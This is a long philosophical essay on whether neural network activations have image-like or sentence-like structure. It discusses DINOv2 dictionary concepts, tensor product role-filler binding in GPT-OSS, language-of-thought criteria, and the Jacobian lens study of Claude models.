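*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without labels. The researchers trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the model's activations for image patches. About eight entries were active per patch, and the dictionary reconstructed over 88% of the variation in the activations. The researchers required each entry to be a mixture of real activations because this makes dictionaries more consistent across training runs.

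They then measured which entries mattered most for three tasks. For separating objects from their surroundings, the 50 most important entries all responded along the objects' edges. For judging depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues and found three main groups of entries. One group responded to perspective, such as converging lines, one to shadows, and one to changes in fine texture. DINOv2 had learned these cues from flat images without information about depth.

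The most important entries for classification often included one that was active everywhere except on the object. In pictures of rabbits, for example, it responded to the patches around the rabbit and stopped responding when the researchers removed the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call such entries "Elsewhere" concepts and interpret them as a learned negation, meaning roughly that the object is in the image but not in this patch.

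If that is right, a vision model represents something that Kozak and Block think pictures cannot. But the same pattern of activity also fits "the surroundings of a rabbit", which contains no negation. An entry tied to one kind of object also lacks the flexibility of the word "not", which can apply to any property. These entries do show that the activations depart from Fodor's Picture Principle, because a patch of grass whose activation depends on a rabbit in another patch does not represent only its own part of the scene.

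Fel and colleagues also found signs that the activations are not simply sums of a few nearly unrelated directions. Three dictionary entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom. Many other entries were more alike than random directions, and some came in opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Within an image, the patch activations formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed information about position. The similarity of the entries is weaker evidence than the smoothness because it is a property of the dictionary, and requiring entries to be mixtures of real activations may have made them more alike.

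### Sums of mixtures

To explain these findings, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, named after a way of adding shapes in geometry. Under this hypothesis, a network has several groups of archetypes, which are landmark points such as a typical rabbit or a typical brown. Each relevant group contributes a mixture of its archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and the activation is the sum of these mixtures. For example, the activation for an image patch might add a mostly rabbit mixture from the animal group, a mostly brown one from the colour group and a mostly fluffy one from the texture group.

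In a simple two-dimensional case, the animal archetypes are rabbit at (4, 0) and cat at (0, 0), and the colour archetypes are brown at (0, 3) and white at (0, 0). A patch that is three quarters rabbit and half brown has the activation

0.75 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 3) = (3, 1.5)

All the possible activations fill a rectangle four units wide and three units high. A concept is then a point or region inside the rectangle, unlike a direction, which has no end. These limits would explain why steering stops working when researchers push an activation past the archetype, where it no longer resembles anything the network normally produces.

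Attention produces sums of this kind automatically. An attention layer has several heads. Each head gives the patches positive weights that add up to 1 and computes the weighted average of a vector from each patch, so the result lies within the region those vectors enclose. The layer adds the results from all its heads, so its output is a sum of mixtures.

Fel and colleagues prove this, but the result holds for any attention layer, whatever the network represents. The vectors being mixed also change with every image, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same. The proof therefore makes the hypothesis plausible but does not show that "rabbit" or "brown" is an archetype in DINOv2.

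The researchers describe their measurements as preliminary. In one test, about ten archetypes per image were enough to rebuild the patches as accurately as the autoencoder did. The comparison favours the archetypes, because they were fitted to each image while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. In another test, the straight line between two patches' activations soon left the region where real activations lie, while a path through a series of similar patches stayed close to it.

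The result for straight lines is not easy to reconcile with the hypothesis. Mixtures of a set of archetypes form a convex region, and a sum of convex regions is also convex, so a straight line between two points in it should never leave it. The hypothesis can still fit the data if different patches draw on different groups of archetypes, which it allows, or if real activations occupy only part of the region.

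Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations of one layer would not reveal the groups. The rectangle in the example could also come from a single group with four archetypes at its corners, one each for a brown rabbit, a white rabbit, a brown cat and a white cat. The network would then represent animal and colour together, but (3, 1.5) would still be a possible activation. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that such sums have no unique decomposition, and suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to find out how the network built them. That seems the right place to look, because the two accounts differ in how the network computes the rectangle.

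### Parallelograms among words

Language models also represent some relations between concepts as straight, parallel steps. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If the steps have the same direction but different lengths, the words form a trapezoid. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) searched for both shapes in Gemma 2 2B by calculating the difference between every pair of vectors and grouping similar differences together.

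The researchers first searched among sparse autoencoder entries and found mostly noise. They then looked at the model's activations for related pairs of words, where the shapes were also poor at first, partly because the largest direction of variation in an early layer mainly encodes word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland", so the step from country to capital looks very different in the two cases. The steps lined up much better after the researchers removed directions unrelated to the relations.

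They used the known relations to choose which directions to keep, so some of this improvement was inevitable. The result would be more convincing if a step learned from some countries led to the capitals of countries left out of the analysis. Where such parallelograms hold up, they are good evidence of separability, because changing male to female has the same effect on the activation whether or not the person is royal.

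### Does continuity make a representation image-like?

If iconic representation means mirroring by degrees, as Block holds, some of these curves are good candidates for it. Gross's *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization* traces this idea to Roger Shepard's work on second-order isomorphism and explains how it differs from Fodor's Picture Principle. Some neurons might represent a duration by how fast they fire. A long duration contains shorter ones as parts, but a rate of 50 spikes per second does not contain a rate of 17. Similarly, Claude's activations for nearby character counts are similar, but the activation for 42 characters has no obvious part that is the activation for 20.

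Like Beck, Gross doubts that this definition fits categories such as "face". He considers whether Block could drop the requirement of degrees and ask only that the representations form a space that mirrors what they represent. Speech sounds could then each have a place in a space of sounds without being matters of degree, just as a town has a location but is either in a state or not.

How we classify the weekdays depends on which version we choose. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the circle has no meaningful values between days, so it doesn't meet the version that requires degrees. It does meet the weaker version, because its seven states follow the order of the calendar. Gross points out that the weaker version has a problem with what he calls loners, which are representations with no obvious neighbours, such as a representation of something simply as an object. Treating a loner as a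 family of one would make the definition trivial, since even words would then count as iconic.

Fel and colleagues cite Peter Gärdenfors as an inspiration for their hypothesis. Gärdenfors treats concepts as regions of a similarity space, an account that Gauker rejects. He holds that these regions are convex, meaning they contain every point on the straight line between any two of their members. Archetypes would correspond to his prototypes. A continuous space can therefore support distinct categories, just as "green" covers many shades. But convexity is a demanding requirement for curves. Each weekday could have its own convex region, but the straight line between two days on opposite sides of the circle passes close to the centre, where points don't represent any day.

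A more basic objection to treating continuity as a sign of an image is that a continuous representation can be free of viewpoint and easy to separate from others. A car's fuel gauge varies smoothly, but it doesn't show the tank from any angle, and it can change while the speedometer stays still. The character count also has no viewpoint, and removing it from the model can have little effect on predictions other than line breaks. The weekdays are also largely separate from the time of day, since changing the hour barely moves the activation around the circle. An additive mixture of manifolds would make a whole activation rather like a dashboard, with a separate and sometimes continuous component for each property. Lande's account of contours similarly combines separate constituents with smooth variation.

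Hue and lightness share one surface in Llama. On a bowl-shaped surface, the circles of hue shrink towards the bottom, so the same change of hue moves the activation less at some levels of lightness than at others. Hue and lightness are therefore less independent than the day and the hour, which is a mild form of holism. But colour as a whole could still be separate from shape. Researchers could test this by moving an activation around the circle of hues and checking whether the model still gives the same answers about the object's shape and position.

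## Whether activations have role-and-filler structure

A dashboard can describe a car with one reading for each property, but "Cats chase dogs" mentions two animals, and a reader has to know which one does the chasing. A network with separate components for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" would still need binding, a record of which animal is the subject and which is the object. In the 1980s, two leading defenders of symbols argued that networks could explain binding only by implementing a symbol system. Researchers can now examine trained networks to see how they bind words to roles.

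### Systematic thought and a dilemma for networks

According to the language of thought hypothesis, people think in an inner language called Mentalese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of someone who derives the Mentalese sentence "Moby Dick is a mammal" from "whales are mammals" and "Moby Dick is a whale". In its minimal form, the hypothesis is that beliefs and desires are relations to compositional inner representations. That is a fairly weak claim, since the British empiricists also thought that complex ideas consist of simpler ones. Most defenders therefore add that Mentalese has logical words such as "not", "if" and "all". William of Ockham worked out a version of the hypothesis around 1323, and Jerry Fodor revived it in 1975.

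Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, Kosslyn's opponent in the imagery debate, used the hypothesis to argue against neural networks in 1988. They started from the observation that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Mentalese explains this easily, because the two thoughts use the same words and the same rules of combination. Inference is systematic too. Anyone who can conclude "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can also conclude "Ann is tall" from "Ann is tall and Bob is short", because the same operation extracts one half of any "and" sentence, whatever it is about.

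Networks can be systematic, but they don't have to be. An engineer can build a network that represents both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", or one that represents only the first. Fodor and Pylyshyn took it to be a psychological law that minds are systematic, and nothing about networks in general explains such a law. This led to a dilemma, because a network with compositional symbols explains systematicity only by implementing a language of thought, while a network without them leaves it unexplained.

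Some critics replied that people are less systematic than the argument assumes. Others looked for an evolutionary explanation, since animals need to track objects whose properties change. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that thoughts have constituents but denied that a network with constituents must be a classical symbol system. He also worked out what such a network's activations could look like.

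### Binding words to roles

The simplest way to combine word vectors is to add them, but a sum loses their order. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1) and "chase" is (0, 1). The vectors for "cats chase dogs" add up to (4, 4), and so do those for "dogs chase cats".

Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, gives each role a vector as well. The words that occupy the roles are the fillers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and arranges the results in a grid. It then adds the grids for all the pairs. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role be (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences:

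```
cats as subject      dogs as object      cats chase dogs

    1   1                3  -3                4  -2
    2   2        +       1  -1        =       3   1

dogs as subject      cats as object      dogs chase cats

    3   3                1  -1                4   2
    1   1        +       2  -2        =       3  -1
```

The two sentences now have different grids. In both, the left column is the sum of the two animals' vectors, (4, 3). The right column is the subject's vector minus the object's, so it changes sign when the animals change places.

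A later layer can recover the fillers by unbinding. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", it takes the dot product of each row with the subject role, (1, 1). This gives 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing both by 2, the dot product of (1, 1) with itself, gives (1, 2), which is "cats". The same steps with the object role, (1, −1), give (6, 2) and then (3, 1), which is "dogs".

Dividing by 2 works here because the two role vectors are at right angles. For other role vectors the calculation is slightly different, but still exact as long as no role vector is a sum of multiples of the others. Giving "chase" a role of its own would therefore require role vectors with at least three numbers. A network with more roles than there are numbers in each role vector can often still recover the fillers, but only approximately.

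A network could instead learn a separate vector for every pairing of word and role, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". With 10,000 words and 10 roles, it would need 100,000 vectors, whereas the tensor product needs only 10,010. The network also could not represent a familiar word in a role that the word never filled in training.

### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that these constituents are not present in the way that words are in a sentence. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", but the grid for "cats chase dogs" consists of the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1, and neither the vector for "cats" nor the grid for "cats as subject" appears in it. Fodor and McLaughlin allowed that such a representation has constituents "in an extended sense". But the classical explanation of systematic inference relies on operations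 that respond to constituents, and they doubted that an operation could respond to constituents that aren't present.

The example also supports them because, if the roles were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same four numbers would encode a sentence with (4, 3) as its subject and (−2, 1) as its object. Until someone specifies the roles, therefore, the grid has no canonical decomposition of the kind Fodor found in sentences.

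Smolensky and others replied that a network can respond to this structure without having the constituents as literal parts. In the example, changing the sign of the right column turns "cats chase dogs" into "dogs chase cats". This operation swaps subject and object without extracting either one. It works for any two animals, just as the rule that infers "A" from "A and B" works for any two sentences.

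The philosopher Murat Aydede accepts such constituents as legitimate but questions whether the resulting networks are non-classical. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, putting words side by side is one way to realise constituents physically, and a tensor product may be another. If so, the network could still be manipulating Mentalese.

The sign change answers the objection that operations can't respond to absent parts, but Fodor and Pylyshyn's original complaint remains because a network doesn't have to learn tensor products. Whether networks learn them anyway is an empirical question.

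### Replacing activations with an equation

In August 2026, R. Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky reported a series of tests in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They used a method called DISCOVER, which tries to reproduce a network's activations with this equation:

activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a filler vector, each r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product. The matrix W and the vector b convert the sum into a vector the same size as the network's activation vector. They also let the formula fit a network that uses the same arrangement in a stretched or rotated form.

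The researchers first choose a role scheme, which is a hypothesis about what roles the network uses. They collect the network's activations for many inputs and train the equation's vectors and weights so that its output matches those activations as closely as possible. Then, for new inputs, they replace the network's activations with the equation's output and let the rest of the network finish the task. An answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right.

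They first tried this on small networks that reverse lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One role scheme numbered the letters from the left and another from the right. A bidirectional scheme did both, so M in Q M Z was second from the left and second from the right. A fourth scheme used each letter's neighbours as its role, and a "bag of words" scheme gave every letter the same role, which discards order.

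With bidirectional roles, all ten copies of the first type of network the researchers tested gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which makes sense for a network that has to start its answer with the last letter. They then studied four types of network on three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its two ends. Average accuracy with bidirectional roles was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other.

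These failures matter because they show that the equation can't fit everything, which makes a good fit informative. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vector for Q M Z, minus the one for Q S, plus the one for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. An arbitrary network need not follow that rule. Having more adjustable numbers doesn't explain the successes either, since the neighbour scheme had 729 roles and did worse than the bidirectional scheme with 21. When the researchers trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order is irrelevant, the bag of words worked reasonably well, which suggests that the networks rely on structure mainly when the task requires it.

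### Seven language models

A language model computes an activation for every token, so McCoy and colleagues had to choose one that might represent a whole sentence. They chose the activation at the full stop, because the full stop comes after all the words in the sentence. For each of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and the much older GPT-2 XL, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from this activation.

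The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". They reproduced lists of three to five nouns exactly more than 85% of the time in most cases, and complex sentences usually more than half the time. The researchers then gave the decoders the equation's output in place of the real activations. Accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences when the roles were subject, verb and object, and about the same for the lists when the roles were bidirectional.

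For complex sentences, bidirectional roles worked much better than roles based on grammar. The same was true when the researchers trained new decoders to produce a diagram of the sentence's grammar instead of the sentence. The full stop seems to store mainly word order.

Decoders were more accurate on the equation's output than on real activations, even though they had been trained only on real activations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy on complex sentences rose from 71% to 96%. The researchers think the model's activations have this structure in a noisy form and that the equation provides a clean version. That is plausible, because the decoders must have learned to use the structure from their training data. But the equation starts from the correct words and positions, so it may also restore information that the model had partly lost. The higher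 score is therefore better evidence of what the decoders rely on than of how much information the activations contain.

### Four domains in GPT-OSS

Those results depend on a decoder that the researchers trained, so they don't show that a language model uses the structure. To find out whether one does, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS on six tasks from four domains that researchers have traditionally modelled with symbols.

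| Domain | What the model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Multiply before adding | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 |
| Logic | Find the first listed conclusion that follows from two premises | "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" give "No gamblers are polite agents" |
| Computer code | Predict what a function does to a list | Putting Q at the start of S, M, V gives Q, S, M, V |
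| Language (three tasks) | Make a sentence passive, put it in the present tense, or turn it into a question | "The professor would visit the musician" becomes "Would the professor visit the musician?" |

The model was right 76% of the time on logic and 94% on passives, and did better on the other tasks. The researchers fitted an equation for each of the model's 25 layers and replaced the activations for every token of the problem, except in wording that all the problems shared.

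Under the best role scheme, each token's activation contains that token and all the earlier ones, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the activation for "poet" would include "spy" in the role of subject noun. GPT-OSS answered almost as accurately with this scheme as with its own activations, and the largest gap was 2.36%, in arithmetic. The scheme outperformed a bag of words, roles based only on word order, and schemes in which each token's activation contained only that token.

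The equation replaces only the model's representation of the problem. For "7 + −6 × 3", it sums one term per token and has no term for the product, −18, so the model still has to calculate the product itself. McCoy and colleagues compare their aim to describing the structure of a feather without explaining how feathers grow. They do not claim that the model computes tensor products.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

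If activations are sums of role-filler pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without changing the others. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract the equation's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and add its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective. The model then behaves as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

The researchers tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3% of the edits had the intended effect. For example, they could replace the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In the present-tense task, they moved descriptions from the object to the subject. This worked for 98.0% of adjectives, 95.8% of relative clauses such as "who surprised the gardener", and 89.2% of phrases such as "near the famous runner".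 Moving a relative clause sometimes required a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change.

Because each token's activation also contains information about earlier tokens, the researchers had to edit many activations at once. When they edited only the word's own activation, replacing the word still worked almost as well, but moving it to another role worked much less well. A word's identity therefore seems to be mostly in its own activation, while its role is spread across the sentence. Edits that followed word order but ignored grammar usually failed.

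These edits are stronger evidence than the sparse autoencoder edits that made a model place Paris in Japan, because those worked just as well with nearly random dictionaries. The equation used for these edits specifies in advance which vector to subtract and which to add, and the researchers fitted it to reproduce activations, without training it on edits.

### Pairs that the equation had not seen

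The equation could succeed without any real binding if it had a separate vector for each pair, such as one for "C in third place". To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs when fitting it. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place, then test the equation on those lists. If the network binds letters to positions in a regular way, the vector for the missing pair can be computed from lists with C in other places and lists with other letters in third place.

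The baseline is the best score possible without regular binding. Suppose three letters of a six-letter list are in positions they never had in the data used to fit the equation, which makes three new letter-position pairs. The other three letters are easy to place. The remaining three can fill the gaps in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so guessing succeeds one time in six. The baseline is 50% for two new pairs and about 4% for four. With a single new pair it is 100%, because only one gap is left. The test is therefore informative only with several new pairs.

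With several new pairs, the equation performed well above the baseline for all seven language models and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, all but arithmetic. Among the small networks, only one combination of network and task failed, though some others varied a lot between copies. The researchers also applied the method to artificial systems whose workings they knew. It generalised when the system had regular binding and failed when it did not.

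This test concerns the network's representations, not its ability to handle new combinations. The researchers withheld pairs from the equation, but the network may have been trained on all of them. Networks often do badly with new combinations. Kim and Linzen (2020) found that networks trained on a word such as "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce regular representations only for combinations that occur in the training data.

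That would leave part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint unanswered, because the network would be systematic only where its experience had made it so. Suitable training can make a network systematic in more cases. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary network on many small artificial tasks, each with its own grammar, and it then combined new words about as well as people did and made similar mistakes. But the network still had to learn to be systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted systematicity to follow from how minds are built.

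### Binding in pictures

Unlike text, which gives a model separate words in order, a picture is not already divided into objects. A red square beside a blue circle also has the same colours and shapes as a blue square beside a red circle. Vision-language models can generate unusual combinations, such as a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* notes that some of their failures come from attaching properties to the wrong objects. Lewis and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP could combine concepts when a picture contained one object, but did much worse when it had to match properties to objects.

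Assouel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, found that vision-language models bind each object's features together using an index based on where the object is, regardless of what it is. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. People make similar errors after a brief glance at two coloured lines.

In these models, an object's location serves as its role, as "subject" and "object" do in a sentence. The index is symbol-like because it does not depend on the object's colour or shape. But the coloured grid also represents a scene by filling locations, and it was a standard example of an image-like format.

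### What a close approximation shows

The grid makes it hard to treat tensor products as evidence of symbols. If the four colours are fillers and the nine cells are roles, a tensor product represents the grid perfectly, and one can unbind any cell to find its colour. Sentences and grids both have role-filler structure, so we have to look at the roles to decide whether an activation is more like a sentence or a grid. For the full stops in the seven models, the roles that worked best were based on position, as in a list or a seating chart. For GPT-OSS, the best roles were ones such as "subject noun" and "object adjective", which are much more like the constituents of a sentence.

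Tensor products also allow fillers and roles to vary continuously, although these experiments used only discrete ones. For instance, a contour in Lande's account could have orientations as fillers and positions along the edge as roles. Fitting the equation with discrete fillers does not rule out that the network can also represent fillers in between.

The choice of tasks also made this result more likely. Each task used inputs built from a few templates, and every word was a single token. The inputs differed only in which items filled which positions, so any differences in their activations had to depend on fillers and roles. But the tasks didn't guarantee that each filler-role pair would add its own vector regardless of the other pairs. That is the discovery, and it amounts to passing the separability test for words in a sentence.

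McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could do all their tasks perfectly. Ordinary prose is less regular. "Polite" may add roughly the same vector to "spy" and "poet" in these templates, but "heavy" means different things in "heavy suitcase", "heavy smoker" and "heavy rain". If the same additive equation worked for such phrases, the choice of tasks would be a much less plausible explanation for its success.

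Another limitation is that the fillers are the words of the input. A language model that has to rewrite a sentence needs to store it, and its representation may have sentence-like structure for that reason alone, like Haugeland's photograph of a written description. The grammatical roles in GPT-OSS go beyond the text itself, which doesn't label any word as the subject, but they are still roles in a sentence. A better test of whether the model reasons in a sentence-like format would be to give it a problem in another form, such as a diagram, and look for the same roles and fillers.

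### What a language of thought requires

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties of a language of thought. They expect these properties to occur together but do not require a representation to have all of them.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence from GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | The representation consists of separate units | Most edits change one word or phrase and leave the rest alone |
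| Role-filler independence | An item stays the same in any role | Good in five tasks, poor in arithmetic |
| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate such as "helped" applies to arguments such as "spy" and "poet" | Partial: edits work when they respect grammar, but the equation treats the verb as one more filler |
| Logical operators | The system has symbols such as "not", "and" and "all" | Weak: "no" and "all" are fillers like any other word |
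| Inferential promiscuity | Many kinds of inference can use the same representation | Untested, because each task had its own equations |
| Abstract content | Symbols can represent categories without details of how things look or sound | Untested, because the fillers were input words |

GPT-OSS does well on the properties that concern how representations combine. There is little evidence for the properties that concern reasoning, which Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about just as much.

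Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, argues that networks have real constituents but not classical ones. Networks learn to bind variables, but they use regions of a vector space that do not always work like separate memory slots, so roles and fillers can be more or less independent. Millière thinks that counting this as a language of thought would make the language-of-thought hypothesis trivial. If the hypothesis requires strict independence, it is substantial, but today's networks do not merely implement it and the dilemma loses its force.

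He also points out that language models, like people, reason more accurately when a problem's content is familiar and plausible. An operation that responded only to the form of "p and q" would work equally well whatever p and q were about, so this effect of content counts against a purely formal system in both people and models. Either could still have a formal system alongside other processes that interfere with it.

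Smolensky has long held a similar view, which he and his colleagues call limitivism. On this view, networks approximate symbol systems and would match them exactly only in some ideal limit, such as unlimited training or no noise. They cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits as evidence that GPT-OSS is approximately but not exactly symbolic. But an edit may also fail because the equation was slightly wrong, so the 9.7% of edits that failed are weak evidence about the model. Limitivism would be easier to test if it predicted which edits should fail.

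### Symbols in the problem or in the mechanism

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* draws on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses to solve it. On this view, symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problems that people and networks solve. Some behaviour, such as producing new sentences, once seemed to require a procedure that uses symbols, but it no longer does because neural networks do it too. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data.

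In this argument, McCoy and co-authors concede that networks behave this way after training on language, computer code and mathematics, which are all products of symbolic systems. They do not rule out symbols in the procedure, but they want new evidence, such as a better understanding of how networks produce this behaviour. The experiments with GPT-OSS provide roughly this kind of evidence. They place symbol-like structure in the mechanism, since changing the structure changes the answer. However, Marr's level of procedures also includes the operations a system performs, and these experiments reveal little about how GPT-OSS gets from its premises to a conclusion.

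Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, asks what kind of hardware a language of thought would need in the brain. In Fodor's classical version, the words of this language, called Mentalese, are digital, meaning each belongs to one of a fixed set of types that the system can reliably tell apart and put in order. Piccinini argues that brains do not work this way, but that some of their representations could still be language-like, because language does not have to be digital. People can read joined-up handwriting, for example. He therefore defends a nonclassical version, in which ordinary neural activity carries some of the structure of natural language.

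His distinction also applies to artificial networks, even though they run on digital computers. The computer's digits encode the individual numbers in an activation, but a word such as "clever" corresponds to a vector spread over thousands of those numbers, and that vector can be stronger, weaker or mixed with noise. GPT-OSS could therefore have a nonclassical language of thought without a classical one. Piccinini's minimum standard for a language-like system requires constituents that act as subjects and predicates, rules that combine them into simple sentences, and further rules that combine those into complex ones. The edits that move "clever" are evidence that the model meets the first requirement and, to some extent, the second. To test the third, researchers could insert the whole representation of a sentence such as "the spy helped the poet" after "if" or "it is false that" and check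 whether the model draws the right conclusions.

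## Whether the recovered units count as concepts

The edits that move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer show that a language model can use one word's vector in different roles. But someone who knows no Finnish can use a grammar book to move a Finnish adjective from one noun to another without having the concept the adjective expresses. Most philosophers think having a concept involves several further abilities.

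### What a concept has to do

One requirement for having concepts is Gareth Evans's generality constraint, the principle that thinkers can freely recombine the parts of their thoughts. Thinkers must also be able to use a concept when the thing it refers to is absent. A person can think about fire when there is no fire nearby, whereas a smoke alarm sounds only when something sets it off. Concepts are also used in inference, so someone with the concept of a spider can infer "it has eight legs" from "it is a spider".

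Finally, it must be possible to misapply a concept. In an example of Jerry Fodor's, someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". This is a mistake, but if the thought meant whatever causes it, the thought would mean "horse or cow on a dark night" and would be correct. So the standard for applying a concept correctly must be something other than what triggers it.

Philosophers disagree about how strict these requirements are, partly because a strict version of the generality constraint would probably imply that most animals lack concepts. A dictionary entry from a sparse autoencoder meets at most some of the requirements. The entry for the Golden Gate Bridge is active when a text names the bridge, but words are a language model's stimulus, so the stimulus is still present.

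Misapplication is even harder to identify. The entry for "starts with S" was inactive for "short", which could be a mistake or a sign that the entry represents something narrower. We can't tell which from the label, because the label comes from the passages that activate the entry, so we need to know what the model does with the entry.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The most direct test so far of how a model uses its representations is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could put into words, then tested what else the model used them for. The title alludes to a theory of conscious access in people, but the paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

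The method builds on an older one, the logit lens. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation with a vector for each token, and the logit lens makes the same comparison with an activation from a middle layer. The result is often gibberish for earlier layers, because later layers change how the activation represents things.

The Jacobian lens corrects for that change. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each number in the final activation would change if each number in the middle activation changed slightly. The results form a table called a Jacobian. They include effects on later tokens, because a model may express something only several words later. The researchers then average the tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which removes effects peculiar to one context. The lens is

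lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

where J is the average table, norm rescales the result, and W has one row for each token. Here is a small example with two prompts, leaving out the rescaling:

```
first prompt      second prompt      average

   2  0               0  0             1  0
   0  1               2  1             1  1
```

The average table turns the activation (2, 1) into (2, 3). If the vector for "the" is (1, 0) and the vector for "spider" is (0, 1), "the" scores 2 and "spider" scores 3. The logit lens would skip the table and score them 2 and 1, ranking "the" first. The dot product of the original activation with (1, 1) also gives "spider" a score of 3, so (1, 1) is the lens vector for "spider" in that layer.

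*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it. This reproduces the readout on one prompt, but reading a word from an activation does not show that the model uses it.

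There are more lens vectors than numbers in an activation, so the same activation can be written as a sum of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths. They call the set of activations these sums can produce the J-space. They chose the limit because, in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding another lens vector after about 25 is no more useful than adding a random direction.

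At that point, the lens vectors account for at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would. Most of the variation therefore lies elsewhere, though *J-Space* points out that this does not mean the vectors occupy 10% of the dimensions or contain 10% of the information.

### Changing a silent step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped the activation's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 such questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

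Swaps of the intermediate step, such as "spider" for "ant", took effect about 17 percent earlier in the sequence of layers than swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6". This suggests that the "spider" swap does not change the answer directly. If it did, because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

A more serious worry is that the lens finds only representations that affect words, so it might exaggerate their importance. To check this, the researchers obtained vectors for the same concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involved each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and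 name it. In the other, they asked questions that required an intermediate step that the model did not write out.

| What the researchers swapped | Named item changed as predicted | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the independent vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space components held fixed | 0% | 6% |

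The first column required the new item to be among the model's five most likely outputs, whereas the second required the new answer to be the most likely one. The part inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of the vector's variation in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second, so its effects are large for its size. This is the strongest evidence that the lens finds something the model relies on.

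Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work internally, considers another explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general direction for French things with a direction for capitals, as the parallelograms among words would allow, instead of first finding France and then looking up its capital. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude, because in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer.

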